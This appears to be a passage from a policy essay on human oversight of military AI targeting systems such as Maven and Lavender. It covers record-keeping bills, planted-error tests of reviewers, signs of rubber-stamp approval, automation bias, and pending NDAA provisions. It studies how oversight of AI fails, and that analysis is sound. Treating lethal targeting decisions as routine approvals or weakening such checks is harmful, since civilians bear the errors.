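U.S. Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, contains the most detailed record-keeping proposal. It would require autonomous weapons and military AI to keep records of target selection data, decision logic and "human operator actions" in enough detail for a review after the strike. But the requirement applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", so a unit under pressure could say that full records were impracticable.

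Kelly also proposes a central record of incidents, modelled on aviation safety reporting. It would include cases in which a system selected a target against the commander's intent, even if nobody fired. Other units could then learn from near misses such as the spreadsheet of exam students in Gaza. Operators could report doubts about a system without fear of reprisal, which matters in a unit where commanders are shouting for more targets.

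The bill does not require a record of how long anyone spent on a file. Time logs are easy to fake, because an analyst can leave a file open without reading it, so they work best alongside a list of the documents the analyst opened. Neither record requires anyone to explain how the AI reached its recommendation, which may be impossible.

Logs record what reviewers did but not how many errors they missed. Supervisors could measure that by inserting files with known faults, such as a second source copied from the first, a photograph of a site taken before a school opened there, or a phone that has changed hands. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is 60 percent. If they also find 90 genuine errors in the same month, then at that rate there were probably about 150, and they missed about 60.

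That estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. With only 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly lie between 46 and 72 percent, which would put the number of missed errors between about 35 and 105. A commander would still learn far more from this rough figure than from an approval rate.

A planted target could reach a real strike list, so the software would have to block these files from leaving the review stage and reveal the error as soon as the reviewer decides. The immediate feedback might also help, since people overseeing AI agents seemed more alert just after a visible failure.

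An army can test the whole rule in an exercise by doubling the number of recommendations without adding staff. If the rule holds, the queue gets longer and reviewers catch the same share of planted errors. If the queue stays short, reviewers have probably started checking less.

### Signs that corroboration has become a formality

An investigator with access to a unit's records could look for these signs:

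- Analysts approve nearly everything. If 90 percent of recommendations are right, a perfect reviewer approves 90 percent, and the independent source in the illustration with 37,000 names would confirm only 64 percent.
- Review times do not vary with difficulty. A tank in an open field should take less time than a man in a crowded apartment block.
- Second sources come from the same database as the recommendation.
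- Analysts almost never ask for anything new, such as a drone flight or a question to an informant.
- The approval rate rises whenever commanders want more targets.
- Nobody can produce a file that a superior sent back.

Some of these signs have innocent explanations. For instance, an earlier screening stage may have removed the weak recommendations, which would raise the approval rate. Several signs together are a good reason to review a sample of files.

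### More automation

Some targeting experts think software should do more of the checking. A program could compare every target record with public sites such as Google Maps and send mismatches to a person. The Los Angeles Times reported that the Pentagon introduced a similar effort, using AI agents, in June 2026. It also reported that Palantir's new tools in Maven look for facts that would disqualify a target, and that one person familiar with them told Bloomberg they had already caught some anomalies. There is no public data on how many they missed.

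Minab is the best argument for this approach. The school had its own website, and a program would have run the same search on the thousandth target as on the first, however tired the staff were. But public maps cannot show who belongs to Hamas, so the method would do little to check a list like Lavender's. Public maps can also be out of date, and an enemy could label a base as a school.

A weak tool could leave more errors in a target list if people rely on it instead of checking for themselves. Suppose 34 of 1,000 target records are out of date and human rechecks find half of them, leaving 17. A program that finds 80 percent leaves about seven if people stop checking, and about three if they continue and their misses are unrelated to the program's. A program that finds only 30 percent leaves about 24 if people stop checking, seven more than with human rechecks alone. Commanders therefore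 need to know a tool's miss rate before they let it replace anyone. The display should also list which sources the tool searched, because staff at US Central Command reportedly took the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that a target was sound.

### The case against using such software

Critics such as the AI safety researcher Heidy Khlaaf argue that these systems are too inaccurate for lethal decisions. Maven's early scores and the pace of recommendations both support this view. If software makes half as many errors per target as people do but produces ten times as many targets, it makes five times as many mistakes, an increase that Slotkin's comparison of error rates would not show.

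High test scores can also mislead. Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026) cites a retired general who contrasted experimental algorithms that were about 98.8 percent accurate with the 80 percent that could qualify a young tank gunner. If a system with 98.8 percent accuracy scanned 1,000 military vehicles and 100,000 civilian ones, it would correctly flag 988 military vehicles but also flag 1,200 civilian ones, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

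However, people made many fatal mistakes in Iraq and Syria before such software was common, and people also made the wrong entry for Minab, which a ban would not have corrected. Khlaaf's objection is most convincing for software that lists people. Someone can check a supposed tank by looking at it, but an army may have no reliable record of who is a militant, which it would need to measure the software's accuracy.

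### Training first

Kahn and colleagues see automation bias mainly as a problem of human factors and training, and their cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did. Training also has the advantage of adding no delay to a strike. Under Kelly's bill, operators would be tested regularly on identifying targets by hand, so that they could still work when the software failed. Another bill, from Kelly and the Republican Tom Cotton, would have the Pentagon study how AI affects its staff's performance.

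Better training might have helped the soldiers in Israel's Gaza division who reportedly skipped corroboration, and the American staff who misunderstood what Maven checked. Training would have made little difference to B., who knew how to investigate a target but worked under a protocol that didn't require it. Just Security also points out that the Senate proposals don't describe what effective training would involve.

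### The cost of delay

Commanders object that slower approval lets attackers escape and fight again, and that a slower campaign may prolong a war and lead to more deaths overall. Lyngaas reports that General Michael Kurilla, who led Central Command until 2025, told an audience in April 2026 that its system could strike over a thousand targets every 24 hours. The retired general David Deptula doubts that a targeting system built for fighting insurgents would be much use in a war with China, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*

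The retired general Eric Wesley and the defence-technology executive Aaron Poynton make a more careful case in Small Wars Journal that a rigid demand for real-time approval could increase both civilian and American deaths. An operator who has been awake for 18 hours and has seconds to respond can't review the target independently, so approval may become a formality. They would rather have commanders set the area, duration, type of target and confidence threshold in advance, and keep a record that others can audit.

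This argument is persuasive for a launcher that is about to fire. Beyer's bill exempts missile defence, but a strike on the launcher itself would apparently still need a second source, so the bill may need a wider exception. Urgency explains much less in the cases where checks failed. The Minab school had been there for years, and Israeli officers often let hours pass between checking on a target and bombing the house.

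Limits set in advance also work only if someone has tested them. By Abraham's account, the Israeli army approved Lavender's lists after checking a sample. This advance human judgement removed the check on each person. Wesley and Poynton would themselves require the most direct human review for systems that select people or operate in populated areas, as was the case in Gaza.

None of the cases shows whether requiring a second source would prolong a war. Beyer's bill would require the Pentagon to report within a year how far its rules had delayed or prevented the use of force. The report would give both sides some evidence, but it should also include the number of mistakes the delays prevented.

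### The September hearing and the questions for Congress

On September 16, 2026, the House's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission heard five witnesses on military AI. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Military Times. She wanted tests under realistic time pressure to show whether operators can interrupt a system and others can trace its decisions. She also warned that AI would not correct a human assumption that certain demographic traits make someone a lawful target. The male-only check in Gaza came close to relying on such an assumption.

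Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, cautioned that some AI systems are hard to audit afterwards. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties state whether AI was involved. This reform would take little effort, but the military would first need records that it apparently lacked for the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi in Iraq. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment asked to what extent the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of thousands of strikes, and called for reviews of whether AI-assisted systems had identified the intended targets. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch noted that information about military AI has often come from journalists and whistleblowers.

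Congress has had trouble getting answers. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth whether AI had identified the Minab school as a target and, if so, "did a human verify the accuracy of this target?" (Common Dreams, *Question for Hegseth*, 2026). On November 2, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) discussed in *Questions for Congress* what lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm.

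An official could truthfully answer yes to the March question if someone had reread the old database entry. Giving an empty answer would be harder if lawmakers asked for the sources in the file, the date of each, the time the reviewer spent and the name of anyone who had relaxed the rules. They could also ask how many targets reviewers had rejected in the week before the war.

### Pending laws and international texts

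Most of the American proposals depend on the annual defence bill. The Senate committee's version, approved in June, would require systems to keep records of target selection data and logic, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also create a record of failures and near misses. According to Just Security, the bill would also require training in how to question and override AI outputs.

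The House version would extend the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to software for target development and strike recommendations. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute calls this a "big change". Retired general Bill Bender supports oversight but worries that Congress will be slow to loosen restrictions as the software improves. Regular results from tests with planted errors would give lawmakers grounds for loosening those restrictions. Just Security's comparison of the two versions mentions no requirement for a second source in either.

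MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its bill 219 to 206 on July 22, eight days after Senate Democrats blocked debate on the Senate's version. Negotiations were continuing in early December. If they fail, the Senate language may have a better chance next year, because Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill behind much of it, is in line to chair the Armed Services Committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

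In its April 2026 revision of targeting doctrine, the Pentagon tells commands to consider criteria for positively identifying a target but leaves vetting optional, the Los Angeles Times reports.

International texts are less demanding. Kahn and colleagues quote a provisional text from the UN talks on autonomous weapons in May 2025, which calls for measures to detect and reduce automation bias as far as possible. A 2023 political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges states to train the people who use or approve such systems. An army could follow both passages and still let its analysts confirm a target using the same data that produced the AI's recommendation.
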